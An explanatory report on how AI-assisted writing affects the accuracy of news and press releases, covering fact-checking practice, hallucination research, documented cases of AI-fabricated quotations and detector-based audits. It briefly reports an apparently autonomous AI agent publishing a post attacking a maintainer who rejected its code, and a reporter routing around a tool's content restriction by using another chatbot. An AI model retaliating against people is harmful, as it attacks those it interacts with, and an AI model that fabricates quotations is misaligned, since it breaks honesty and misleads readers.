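# AI-Assisted Writing and the Accuracy of News and Press Releases

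## How news and press releases are checked, and where AI enters

Journalists and press officers now use language models to write, condense and edit what they publish. These programs are trained on large amounts of text to generate new text. Some writers have the model produce a whole article, while others use it for smaller tasks, such as shortening an interview or smoothing a paragraph. An *AI draft* is any text meant for publication that a language model has written, condensed or reworded, in whole or in part. An *unchecked draft* is an AI draft published without anyone comparing its facts and quotations with the original sources.

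Whether AI-assisted writing has lowered the quality of news depends on what counts as quality. Here quality mainly means accuracy, which *Accuracy In Journalism* treats as an important standard for judging reporting because it requires journalists to check whether the facts they present are true. An accurate text gets its facts right, puts quotation marks only around words the named person said, and claims no more than the evidence supports. Any other words in quotation marks are a *fabricated quotation*, even if they fairly paraphrase the person, and a claim that goes beyond the evidence is an *exaggeration*. Style and originality are separate matters, so a dull, formulaic article can be entirely accurate.

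### From the source to the page

A news story starts with a witness, an official, a court filing or a scientific paper. The reporter interviews people, reads documents, takes notes and writes the story. An editor reads it, and then the copy desk, the editors who give a text its last reading, corrects the language and often writes the headline.

Who checks the facts varies by type of publication. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) describes two arrangements. Under the newspaper model, the journalist is mostly responsible for accuracy. The editor challenges doubtful claims and looks for gaps in the sourcing but does not check the story line by line. Copy editors at some papers check spellings, statistics and place names against written material but rarely call anyone back. Under the magazine model, a fact-checker who took no part in the reporting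 compares every claim with the reporter's material and sometimes interviews the sources again.

Daily papers have too many stories and too little time to check them the way magazines do. A 2003 explainer in Slate noted that The New York Times, like virtually every other daily, did not use fact-checkers on its news stories, and that its guidelines usually made the writer alone responsible for checking spellings, locations and job titles. *Who is checking the checkers* counts about 16 fact-checkers at The New Yorker and about ten at the whole Times, mostly for its magazine and opinion pages.

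Quotations are a weak point even where checkers exist. Magazine checkers, according to the same Slate explainer, did not verify quotes word for word. Borel and colleagues found that some outlets let checkers read quotes back to the people who gave them, while at others a checker could be fired for doing so. So the reporter who has the recording may be the only person able to catch a misquotation.

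Checking had also become less thorough well before language models arrived. Of the science outlets that Borel and colleagues surveyed, 34 percent relied on designated fact-checkers and 15 percent on copy editors; the rest left checking to some combination of the journalists and editors who had produced the story. About half did not fact-check stories compiled from other outlets' reporting. Online copy got less attention than print. In a 2009 article for *Nieman Reports*, Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, cited a survey of 155 US newspapers in which only half always copyedited the stories they posted online, and a quarter of the larger papers never did.

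### From the press office to the newsroom

A press officer at a company, university or agency drafts a press release from an interview, a report or a paper. A manager, perhaps a lawyer, and the executive or scientist it quotes then approve it. Press officers commonly write the quote themselves and send it to the named person to accept or amend. That person's approval makes the words their own, so a quote written this way but never approved is fabricated, however plausible it sounds. Approvers mostly check whether the organisation is content with the text, which is a weaker test than whether the text is true.

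The organisation may then pay a distribution wire to send the release to newsrooms and post it on websites. These services differ from news agencies such as Reuters, which employ reporters. A wire's staff typically check who sent the release and whether the text is in order, but leave responsibility for the claims with the organisation. The journalist who receives the release is usually the first person with a professional duty to question it.

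Journalists may not doubt press releases enough. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) cites a 2002 study by Breiden of how the major German news agencies used press releases. The agencies generally reproduced the material accurately, and most of the factual errors in their copy were already in the releases. An earlier German study by Baerns found that about 90 percent of agency news was correct, but that newspapers did not fix the errors in the rest.

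### Why a language model produces false statements

A *hallucination* is fluent model output that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. A model learns the patterns of its training text and generates text that fits them. This process produces both true and false sentences, so a hallucination does not mean the model has malfunctioned. Unless someone gives the model a document or connects it to a search tool, it has no source to work from.

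Spelling follows patterns, and language models rarely get it wrong, but facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading model of the time for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. The models gave three titles that sounded like computer science dissertations, but none was correct.

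Their mathematical argument links a model's errors in writing to its errors in judging. If plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, the model's error rate when generating statements will be at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting statements into valid and invalid. Birthdays meet this condition because every correct date has 364 incorrect alternatives. If nothing in the training text distinguishes the right date from the others, the model sorts dates badly and so must also generate wrong ones. So if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after that first stage of training.

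Later training could teach a model to abstain when unsure. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. News copy is full of facts like birthdays: a councillor's age, a deputy's exact job title, the year a factory closed.

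Giving the model the source material removes much of this difficulty, because the model then has the age and the job title. Some of the difficulty remains, so asking for a summary or a polish carries the same kind of risk as asking for an article. When an editor shortens an interview by deleting sentences, everything left was in the original, whereas a model writes a new text that draws on both the interview and its training. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) reviews research in which summarising programs added names, dates and quantities that were not in the source article. The two recurring causes it gives are failing to follow the supplied text closely and relying too much on what the model learned in training.

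Light AI editing can also make a claim inaccurate. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an AI editor that changes "roughly" to "exactly" before the figure 1.5 percent, adding a precision that nobody measured. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI rewriting changes a claim's stated certainty. They asked five models to paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings or rewrite them as The New York Times might report them. Paraphrasing changed the certainty in 38 to 64 percent of outputs, depending on the model, and news rewriting in 44 to 75 percent. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, partly by adopting conventions of science journalism such as "Scientists have discovered". The models were mostly small, and another model judged the certainty, though its judgments matched the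 human consensus better than the average individual annotator's did. Human writers also inflate findings, and did so long before AI.

Readers expect quotation marks to enclose an exact copy, but an AI model can generate the words between them like any others. Much depends on the instruction. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), a tiny test on ten transcripts, the instruction was to give concerns drawn from the parent's own words, with no requirement to copy them exactly. Only 47 percent of GPT-5.4's quotations matched the transcript, or 59 percent ignoring punctuation. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) required exact copying from medical guidelines, and the same model backed 98 percent of its claims with a verbatim quote. The languages and tasks differ too much for a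 clean comparison, but a reporter who asks for "some good quotes" is giving an instruction closer to the first.

A quotation can be genuine and still not support the claim it is attached to. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quote to 98 percent of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37 percent of them. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) found a similar problem in a task closer to reporting, in which AI tools from mid-2025 answered questions about a collection of up to 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok. Twelve of the 40 answers contained a hallucination. A few involved fabricated quotations, but names and numbers were mostly right. The main problem was attribution, as when a tool presented a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as fact. Forty answers on one topic are too few to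 establish a general error rate, but they show that a reporter would need to check attribution.

### Where AI enters the chain

Newsrooms use AI at many points in their work. Attard, Davis and colleagues report in *Gen AI and Journalism* (2025) that in June 2025 the BBC rolled out one tool that summarises stories for journalists to edit and another that rewrites copy from partner newsrooms in BBC style. Journalists at the Financial Times have experimented with AI headlines. Use is uneven, and Attard and colleagues cite one 2025 survey in which 49 percent of journalists used AI daily and an Australian one in which 63 percent had not used generative AI at work in the past year.

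The table lists the main points of entry, with the original that someone would need to open in order to catch a mistake.

| Where AI enters | What the model does | What a checker must open |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Tidies or organises a reporter's notes | The raw notes or the recording |
| Transcripts | Turns speech into text | The recording |
| Summaries | Condenses a report, hearing or paper | The full document |
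| Drafts | Writes an article or release from notes or a prompt | Every source behind it |
| Rewrites | Polishes, shortens or changes the style | The version before the rewrite |
| Headlines | Compresses the story into a line | The story itself |
| Supplied quotes | Writes a source's emailed comment | The person, by phone or face to face |

Only the headline can be checked from the finished story alone. In every other row, the reporter, the press officer or the source holds the evidence, and an editor or copy editor in the newspaper model does not normally see it. Editors catch what looks wrong, so they can miss hallucinations, which tend to look plausible. If the reporter has used AI to read the document as well as write the story, there may be nobody in the newsroom who has compared the two. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of 209 works, argues that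 editorial judgement drifts to language models in this way, through everyday habit and convenience, without anyone having set a policy.

The last row is outside the newsroom's control, because a reporter can copy an AI-generated quote accurately and still print something that no person said. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) applied an AI detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, to long quotations. Even among articles that the detector labelled human-written, 3.4 percent contained a quotation that it flagged as AI. A flag is not proof, but sources who answer emailed questions with a chatbot would produce this pattern. Some sources are themselves invented. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, reported that a widely quoted psychology expert did not exist.

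### How often newspapers erred before AI

The best baseline for judging whether accuracy has fallen comes from Maier. For a study published in 2005, he sent each of 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers to a main source in the story, with a questionnaire. Sources returned 3,287 questionnaires. Porlezza and colleagues explain that an error was whatever the source marked as one on a two-part checklist. Factual errors included misquotations, wrong headlines, misspellings and wrong numbers, names or dates. Subjective errors covered material that was technically correct but misleading, such as a missing essential fact, a distorted quote or a sensationalised account.

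Sources found at least one factual error in 48 percent of the stories and at least one subjective error in 46.5 percent. Counting both kinds, 61 percent of stories had an error, according to the table from Maier's paper that Jonathan Stray reproduces. Sources reported a misquotation in 21 percent of stories and sensationalism in 18 percent. Most of the errors were minor, and the average factual error rated 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Errors were also common in 1936, when Mitchell Charnley, who invented the method, found them in 46 percent of articles.

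Relying on sources to judge accuracy has drawbacks. Sources and reporters often disagree about what counts as an error, and an earlier study found that sources judged reporters they knew more leniently. Sources may also miss errors in parts of a story that concern other people. Still, when researchers in Ireland fact-checked 54 newspaper items themselves in 2009, they found errors in 29, a share close to the American figure. Maier's sample excluded wire copy, so it provides no baseline for agency stories or press releases.

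Comparisons with AI-assisted work depend on how errors are counted. An audit that counts only invented facts, or counts errors per claim instead of per story, will give a much lower number for the same articles. Comparing that number with Maier's 61 percent would make AI look like a great improvement.

Corrections are an even poorer guide to accuracy. Maier followed up stories from ten newspapers, this time counting only factual errors and again taking the sources' word for them. According to Slate, the study found 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories, and the papers published 23 corrections, covering fewer than 2 percent of the flawed stories. Although 130 sources said they had asked for a correction, the papers ran four. A paper that publishes more corrections may be making more errors, or it may be making more effort to hear about them. The New York Times averaged one correction a day in 1982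 and nine in 2004, by which time it was inviting complaints by email and a toll-free line. A rise in corrections that mention AI could likewise reflect more errors or more effort to find them, and it would leave out the errors that nobody reported.

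## Documented cases of AI errors in published articles

Most errors are never corrected, but a few corrections explain step by step how an error happened. The fullest accounts come from editors' notes and from writers who publicly described what they had done. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of cases in the British trade publication Press Gazette, had 33 entries by October 2026. Sorting the cases by the point at which AI text entered the article is useful because errors that enter at the same point tend to need the same check.

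### Summaries that became quotations

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular Python charting library. He had turned down a code contribution from what appeared to be an autonomous AI agent, and the agent's account then published a post attacking him by name. The story attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog post about the episode. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one that he never wrote, a warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".

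Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, who co-wrote the story, explained on Bluesky what had happened. Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* and Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* quote much of his statement. He was working from bed with a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's post to a draft from the day before. He tried an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to list exact passages from the post for his outline. The post described harassment, which triggered a content restriction, and the tool would not process it. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with paraphrases of Shambaugh's words. These went into his outline notes as quotations, and he did not compare them with the post before moving them into the draft.

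Shambaugh had guessed at a different cause in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, so he supposed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up quotations instead. If Edwards's account is right, ChatGPT had the text and still produced false quotations. That fits the small test in which GPT-5.4 often misquoted interview transcripts.

Searching the blog post for each quoted sentence would have revealed the error in a minute or two. Nobody at Ars Technica contacted Shambaugh. He said publicly that the words were not his, and the site withdrew the story on the day it appeared. The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised that Sunday and said the site's written policy already barred unlabelled AI material. Edwards lost his job within about two weeks.

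Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* describes an article of 14 April 2026 in which the paper's Canada bureau chief quoted Poilievre, the leader of the Conservative Party, on members of parliament who had switched parties. In the quotation, which the article attributed to a March speech, he called them turncoats and told them to resign that night and run in a by-election the next day. He had actually said, in an April speech, that voters should be able to petition to remove a member who switches. Both versions express anger at the defectors, so the false one sounded like him, but it made a demand of particular people, while his actual words proposed a change in the rules.

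The editors wrote that the remark was an AI summary of Poilievre's views that the AI "rendered as a quotation", and that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned (editors' note, reproduced in Willison, 2026). The false quotation ran in print on page A7 and stayed online until 1 May, 17 days after publication. The editors did not name the tool or the person who spotted the error, and the paper declined to comment further to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR).

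Peter Vandermeersch repeatedly published AI-fabricated quotations in a newsletter about journalism, which he wrote from October 2025 as a fellow of the media company Mediahuis. He had previously edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and run Mediahuis Ireland, the country's largest newspaper group. In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch wrote that he had summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Notebook tool and worked from the summaries, "trusting they were accurate". Menno van den Bos, a freelancer writing for NRC, found quotations he could not verify in 15 of the 53 posts. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports dozens of fabricated quotations. Two Mediahuis newspapers, the Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph, reprinted some of the posts and later took them down.

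Vandermeersch said he should have presented the words as paraphrases, but that explains only part of what he published. Emily Bell, a Columbia University professor whom he misquoted, wrote in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that he had attributed quotations to eight people from a special CJR issue on the future of journalism. None of the eight said anything like those words in the issue, so there was nothing to paraphrase. A model summarising the issue seems to have generated both the remarks and the names of some plausible speakers.

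The Irish Times, in *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026), pointed out that Vandermeersch's explanation left open whether the tools had invented the quotations or had produced indirect summaries to which he added quotation marks. In the first case he had failed to verify the quotations, and in the second he had broken a basic rule of reporting, whatever software he used. His account suggests that both happened, since he admitted that some quotations reflected his interpretation of people's words. He also wrote that the models produce "irresistible quotes". He had noticed months before NRC's story that some of the quotations were false, but he neither corrected them nor warned the editors who had reprinted them.

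In May 2026, the Danish newspaper Berlingske published an article about a report on protecting drinking water by the country's economic advisers. The article falsely cited three experts and shortened a quotation from the advisers. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) shows the wrong quotation beside the right one. The advisers had written that, despite uncertainty in both of their estimates, cleaning the water would have to become very cheap before it was preferable to a ban. Berlingske left out the uncertainty without marking the cut, so the quotation exaggerated the advisers' claim even though every word in it was genuine.

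The article also cited three professors. Information, a rival daily, could not find two of them. The third name belongs to a real researcher who works at a different university from the one given in the article and had not spoken to Berlingske. Tobitt explains that the AI tool was meant to summarise expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article, but it never received that article and produced its own experts instead. Checking the earlier article would have shown that the names were not in it. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs.

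### Facts from a chatbot with no source

Politiken, another Danish daily, had built a tool that makes fact boxes from the paper's archive. In May 2025, a fact box beside its feature about an author contained mistakes about his prizes and published books. The editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, told the trade magazine Journalisten that a staff member had used an open AI tool instead of the paper's own and that nobody had checked the result. Models without a source often get facts such as prizes, book titles and birthdays wrong.

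Politiken's printed correction was harder to follow. Politiken attributed the errors to the testing of new AI tools, then described those tools as drawing on the paper's archive. A reader would reasonably have concluded that the archive tool had failed, but according to Kestler, nobody had used it.

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list in which many of the books do not exist. That January, the Dutch edition of Harper's Bazaar had published an article on the five best Dutch books of 2024. Thomas Heerma van Voss, who wrote one of them, noticed that the article got the plots of his book and the others wrong. He asked ChatGPT what his book was about and got a similar answer. The magazine took the article down, fixed some errors and republished it without telling him whether AI had written it. The publisher only confirmed that it had after the public broadcaster NOS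 asked.

### Material that an editing tool added

Some writers used AI on drafts they had already written. In January 2026 The New York Times ran a review by the freelancer Alex Preston of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her*. A reader later told the paper that the review's language and details resembled those of an earlier review in The Guardian. Preston said that he had run his own draft through an AI tool, which had added language from the Guardian review, and that he had failed to notice and remove it. The Times stopped working with him.

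This was a failure of originality, and the borrowed passages may well have been accurate. But a tool that can insert another critic's sentences into a finished draft can also insert a wrong fact. The writer could have caught either by comparing the edited version with his own draft line by line. His editors at the Times could not make that comparison because they had never seen the first draft.

Similar errors have affected quotations in a book. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says he used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine his book's language, and that it "fixed" some quotations during editing. The manuscript went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but the published book still contained 26 faulty quotations, including one attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher that she never said.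 A New York Times reporter found the problem within a week of publication. According to Rosenbaum, his editors caught obvious hallucinations, such as dead links and false reference numbers, but missed some that read smoothly.

### Drafts that had passed human review

The oldest well-documented case is from the technology site CNET, whose personal finance team began using an in-house AI engine to draft short explainers in November 2022. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the AI drafts before publishing them. After a justified complaint about factual errors in one story, the team audited all 77 AI-drafted stories and corrected 41. A few needed substantial correction, and others had incomplete company names, transposed digits or vague wording. Transposed digits are easy to miss when editing for prose because the sentence still reads normally.

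McClatchy, which owns the Sacramento Bee, has a tool that rewrites staff stories for different audiences. In April 2026, the tool rewrote a Bee story about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from Congress. One sentence in the new version combined the experiences of different accusers. The reporters who wrote the original story had reviewed the new version, as company policy required, but missed the error.

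CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) suggests that the AI tool gives reporters the extra job of checking its copy for mistakes they would never have made themselves. McClatchy said an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. The newspaper removed the line without publishing a correction, apparently against its own policy. So a reviewer can have all the evidence and still miss that a statement is misattributed.

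The most recent such trial is at the Daily Beast, an American news site. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reported in late October that the site had used AI to write its "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. An error got through despite the trial's guardrails.

Politico, which covers American politics, offered paying subscribers a product that writes reports on demand from its journalists' work. Because the reports are instant, editors have no time to read them first. Tani (2025), in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, reported the staff union's complaint that the product had described a lobbying effort by a nonexistent guild of basket weavers.

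### Chatbot replies left in the text

On 13 May 2026 The Telegraph published a story about Donald Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping. A paragraph halfway down offered two more subheadings, to keep up an "authoritative, broadsheet pace". In July the local news site Bristol Live ended a Facebook post with a chatbot's offer to write other headlines or shorten the story further. The same month, an article in Marie Claire Australia about a film of the *Odyssey* included a remark that one phrase "lands more naturally" than another. The magazine's publisher, Are Media, said the reporter had used AI to refine the wording, as company policy allows.

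Cases of leftover chatbot text are the easiest to prove but the least informative about accuracy. A reporter could research and check a whole article, ask a chatbot to tighten one paragraph, and copy too much of the reply. None of the three outlets is known to have published a false fact this way. However, the leftover text shows that nobody read the final version attentively after the last paste, so any fact the model changed in that step would also have been published.

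An April 2026 article on Space Daily opened with a chatbot's statement that it now had all the verified sources it needed and would write the article. The site's owner, Brown Brothers Media, had also published under the names of nonexistent contributors with invented credentials.

### Contributors who did not exist

A freelancer writing as "Margaux Blanchard" sold stories to several British and American publications, including Wired and Business Insider, before Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, received a suspicious pitch and alerted Press Gazette. Most of the published stories named people whose details Press Gazette could not verify.

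Wired published its Blanchard story in May 2025 and soon removed it because of an unusual request about payment. It later called the story an AI fabrication and admitted that neither a fact-checker nor a senior editor had properly reviewed it, though work by first-time contributors should generally get both reviews. Business Insider removed two essays in August 2025 and then reviewed others. By September it had taken down 38 because of doubts about their authors' identity or truthfulness.

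Payment details also exposed a Mississippi Free Press columnist in April 2026, when the name on the invoice did not match the byline. The editor said the column itself had not seemed unusual.

In September 2026 the journal *Science* removed a news article after learning that its author had impersonated Caroline Williams, an established British science journalist. The real Williams had posted warnings about the scam, which the editors saw three months after publication. The editors and the people interviewed for the article had dealt with the impostor only by email. Williams later saw the original draft and called it "dry, clunky and badly written". *Science* had put it through several rounds of editing, which made it more readable but did not verify who had written it. When the journal removed the article, it had found no specific factual errors, but two of the quotations had already appeared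 in stories by other writers.

In 2025, Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of The Local in Toronto, telephoned people quoted in articles by a freelancer called Victoria Goldiee, and several told him they had never spoken to her. Four publications took down her work.

The largest operation came to light in October 2026, when OpenAI reported that ChatGPT accounts originating in Iran had placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets since July 2025, under seven fake bylines. The users had ChatGPT review and refine long English-language articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran. One reached the Port St Joe Star, a Florida weekly, in an email from a think tank. Because the think tank regularly supplied the paper with columns, the publisher did not check the author. The deception was mainly about who wrote the articles, and OpenAI's findings do not show how many of their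 factual claims were false. Fake bylines long predate language models, but the models let writers produce fluent English articles, and answer editors' queries just as fluently, at almost no cost.

### When AI may not be the cause

On Friday 5 December 2025, two Adelaide radio stations, Triple M and SAFM, aired six bulletins naming Dylan Hogarth as the man suspected of attacking police officers with a hammer and escaping custody. The stations told listeners to call the emergency number if they saw him. Hogarth was the newspaper reporter who had written that morning's story about the manhunt. A person or a piece of software appears to have mistaken his byline for the suspect's name. His friends sent alarmed messages, and the stations issued corrections online within the hour.

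The stations' owner, Southern Cross Austereo, had recently cut newsroom jobs and introduced software with AI features for gathering information and drafting bulletins. Lee (2025), in *SCA's newsroom AI rollout hits its first major crisis*, reports that the company's preliminary finding was human error, though an executive did not rule out that the AI system played a part. So there is no established link to AI. Either a language model or a producer copying from a web page could mistake a byline for a suspect's name, and the timing of the job cuts is no evidence either way.

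It is also unclear whether AI was involved in a story that Cleveland.com published in September 2026 under the name of a reporter who was on her honeymoon and had not written it. The site now credits the story to a desk that uses AI tools, but it said only that her name was added by mistake.

### Who found the errors

The table omits cases where AI's role is uncertain. "Not disclosed" means neither the outlet nor published accounts provide the information.

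| Case | Entry point | Missed check | Who found it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | Paraphrases noted as quotations | Search the blog post for the words | The man misquoted | Hours |
| New York Times, Poilievre | AI summary in quotation marks | Open the speech | Not disclosed | 17 days at most |
| Vandermeersch | AI summaries of reports | Open the reports | A freelancer for NRC | Months |
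| Berlingske | Tool that never received its source | Open the earlier article and the report | A reporter at Information | Under a month |
| Politiken | Open chatbot | Check each item against the archive | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Harper's Bazaar (Netherlands) | AI-written list | Open the books | An author on the list | Not disclosed |
| New York Times book review | AI edit of a finished draft | Compare the edit with the draft | A reader | About two months |
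| CNET | AI drafts from editors' outlines | Check names and figures | A complaint, then CNET's audit | Up to two months |
| Sacramento Bee | AI rewrite of a staff story | Match each claim to its witness | Not disclosed | Shortly after publication |
| Telegraph | Chatbot reply left in | Read the final text | Not disclosed | Shortly after publication |
| Bristol Live | Chatbot reply left in | Read the final text | Facebook users | Not disclosed |
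| Marie Claire Australia | Chatbot reply left in | Read the final text | Not disclosed | About a day |
| Wired, "Blanchard" | Invented contributor | Fact-check and senior edit | Wired, after an odd payment request | Soon after publication |
| *Science* | Impersonated contributor | Speak to the writer | *Science*, after the real writer's warnings | Three months |

The people known to have found these errors were usually outsiders with a particular reason to look. Shambaugh was reading about himself, and Heerma van Voss about his own book. The reader who found the problem in the Times review had evidently read the Guardian's review. Van den Bos and the reporter at Information were fact-checking another newsroom's work.

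### Why the cases give no error rate

One well-documented case proves that an error can reach print in a particular way, and it often shows which check would have stopped it. Documented cases alone do not show how often this happens, because outlets do not publish the number of articles they produce with AI.

After a complaint about one story, CNET checked all its AI-drafted explainers and corrected 41 of them, or 53 percent. That is close to Maier's 48 percent for newspaper stories, but the two figures are hard to compare because CNET's editors were auditing their own short explainers and counted vague wording as a fault. The AI engine CNET used also dates from 2022, and models have changed a great deal since.

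Some errors are also more likely to be discovered than others. Someone who is misquoted may see the fabricated quotation and object, and any reader can spot a leftover chatbot reply. But usually nobody complains when a model gets the year of a factory closure wrong or changes "may" to "will". The known cases therefore over-represent fabricated quotations and invented people, and probably under-represent wrong dates, inflated claims and misattributed opinions. Even people who are misquoted can be slow to find out. Bell learned of the quotation attributed to her only when Van den Bos contacted her.

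Public cases also leave out the errors that editors caught. The Grind, a Toronto magazine, delayed its food issue in June 2025 because its editors realised several commissioned articles were probably AI-written, including one whose author admitted that its people and places were composites. Other newsrooms may stop such articles every week without announcing it. Quiet fixes also go unnoticed, as the Sacramento Bee's would have if a union dispute had not drawn CJR's attention to the tool.

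Tobitt's list has two cases from 2023, none from 2024, ten from 2025 and 21 from the first ten months of 2026. Part of this increase comes from better record-keeping. Tobitt introduced the list as a new page in the spring of 2026 and asked readers to send in missing cases. The April version had 12 entries, and of the 21 added by October, six were cases from March 2026 or earlier, including those of Ars Technica and Vandermeersch. AI use and press interest in it were also growing over the same period.

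Not all the entries concern accuracy either. Some involve AI-altered photographs, and several are disputes over whether a writer should have used AI at all, as with opinion pieces in the Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal. In a recent case outside the list, The Martello Journal (2026) apologised on 3 December in *We Got Hosed* for publishing work that it was confident AI had written. Anonymous tipsters had sent the editors an analysis of the contributor's other writing. The contributor denied the allegation, and nobody had claimed that the work contained a factual error.

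In most of these cases, the evidence that AI caused the error is the word of the person responsible. Edwards gave a detailed and plausible account of how the error happened, but no one has published the chat in which the paraphrases appeared. Blaming a chatbot is less damaging to a journalist than admitting to inventing a quotation. Conversely, a writer who breaks a ban on AI has a reason to describe the mistake as ordinary carelessness.

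Reviews of the same writer's other work are more informative than the individual errors. Ars Technica reviewed recent articles and found no further problems, and the Times found none in Preston's earlier reviews. Van den Bos found unverifiable quotations in more than a quarter of Vandermeersch's posts. These reviews differed in who did them and how thorough they were, and an outlet has an interest in finding that an error was isolated. Berlingske hired an outside consultant to check everything else its journalist had published since the start of the year. The consultant found no more AI errors, but did find small mistakes unrelated to AI in four other articles.

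## Audits of published articles: how much is AI-written and how accurate it is

An audit examines ordinary published articles, whether or not anyone has complained about them. To audit AI-assisted writing, researchers must first identify which articles contain AI text, because newspapers seldom label it, and then check the facts. Several teams have used AI detectors for the first step. The second requires a person to read each article and look up its claims, and the most direct comparison of accuracy so far covers 200 articles.

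That comparison and the largest count of AI text in newspapers both come from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, by Jenna Russell of the University of Maryland and seven colleagues. The study covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. The team started from a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept those with a working feed of new articles. About twice a week they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each, and they took articles from a few large papers from a commercial archive. The sample leans towards small and regional papers and excludes print-only papers.

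The team then ran every article through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, which labelled 5.2 percent AI-generated and 3.9 percent mixed. In total, it flagged 17,059 articles, or 9.1 percent. Of the 34,608 writers in the sample, 1,453 had at least one flagged article.

In May 2026 the team re-scored these articles with a newer version of the detector, Pangram 3.3, and by 12 June had added articles published up to that date, according to *Updates* (2025), the changelog on AI News Audit's website. The changelog gives no revised overall share. Its 9 percent figure for summer 2025 comes from the original version, Pangram 2.0. A new version can label an old article differently, although the examples in the paper kept their labels under version 3.2.

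### Which newspapers publish AI text

Pangram flagged 1.7 percent of articles at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. A minority of small papers with very high shares raised the average for that group. The median flagged share was 2.9 percent at small papers and 1.8 percent at large ones, and a rank-based test found no significant difference between the two groups. Pangram labeled every article at one outlet, Argonaut, as AI-generated, and the researchers could find no trace of its staff.

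The share of articles flagged for AI use varied just as much by owner. It was above 15 percent at two chains of local papers, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and below 1 percent at Hearst and at Nash Holdings, which owns The Washington Post. At Advance Publications, which discloses that it uses AI for weather reports, 81 percent of those reports were flagged. Boone's flagged articles covered many subjects and included two-thirds of its science and technology coverage.

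Weather had the highest AI score of any topic in the whole sample, at 27.7 percent. A weather report turns numbers into standard sentences, so automating it carries little risk if the numbers are right. The scores for science and technology (16.1 percent) and health (11.7 percent) are more worrying, because models that rewrote scientific findings in tests by Belem and colleagues often made them sound more certain. Crime and war, where a mistake can do serious harm, scored 5.2 and 4.3 percent.

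The detector flagged 31 percent of articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, and 8 percent of articles in English. Some newspapers may translate their stories by machine, so the researchers tested whether translation could explain the gap. They had GPT-4.1 translate 300 of the English articles into 12 languages and ran the detector again. Translation usually lowered the AI score, and only four of the 100 articles labelled human in English were flagged as AI in Spanish. Translation alone is therefore unlikely to account for the 31 percent. The test also showed that the detector can miss machine-translated text, since it labelled nearly all of those Spanish versions human even though GPT-4.1 had written every sentence.

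### How far to trust the detector

Pangram is a neural network that its founders, Emi and Spero (2024), trained on human documents and on "synthetic mirrors" of them, which are AI texts on the same subject and of similar length. After the first round of training, they ran it on a large body of human writing, made mirrors of the documents it misclassified as AI, and trained it again with these added. This second round trains the detector on human writing that resembles a chatbot's.

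Pangram labels an article by dividing it into segments, estimating the probability that each is AI-written, and combining the results. It has seven labels, which Russell and colleagues merged into three. Their mixed group includes articles in which some segments looked human and others AI, as well as those Pangram labelled "possibly AI" or "likely AI". Some of the 3.9 percent are therefore articles the detector was unsure about, so the figure is not a count of articles that a person and a machine wrote together.

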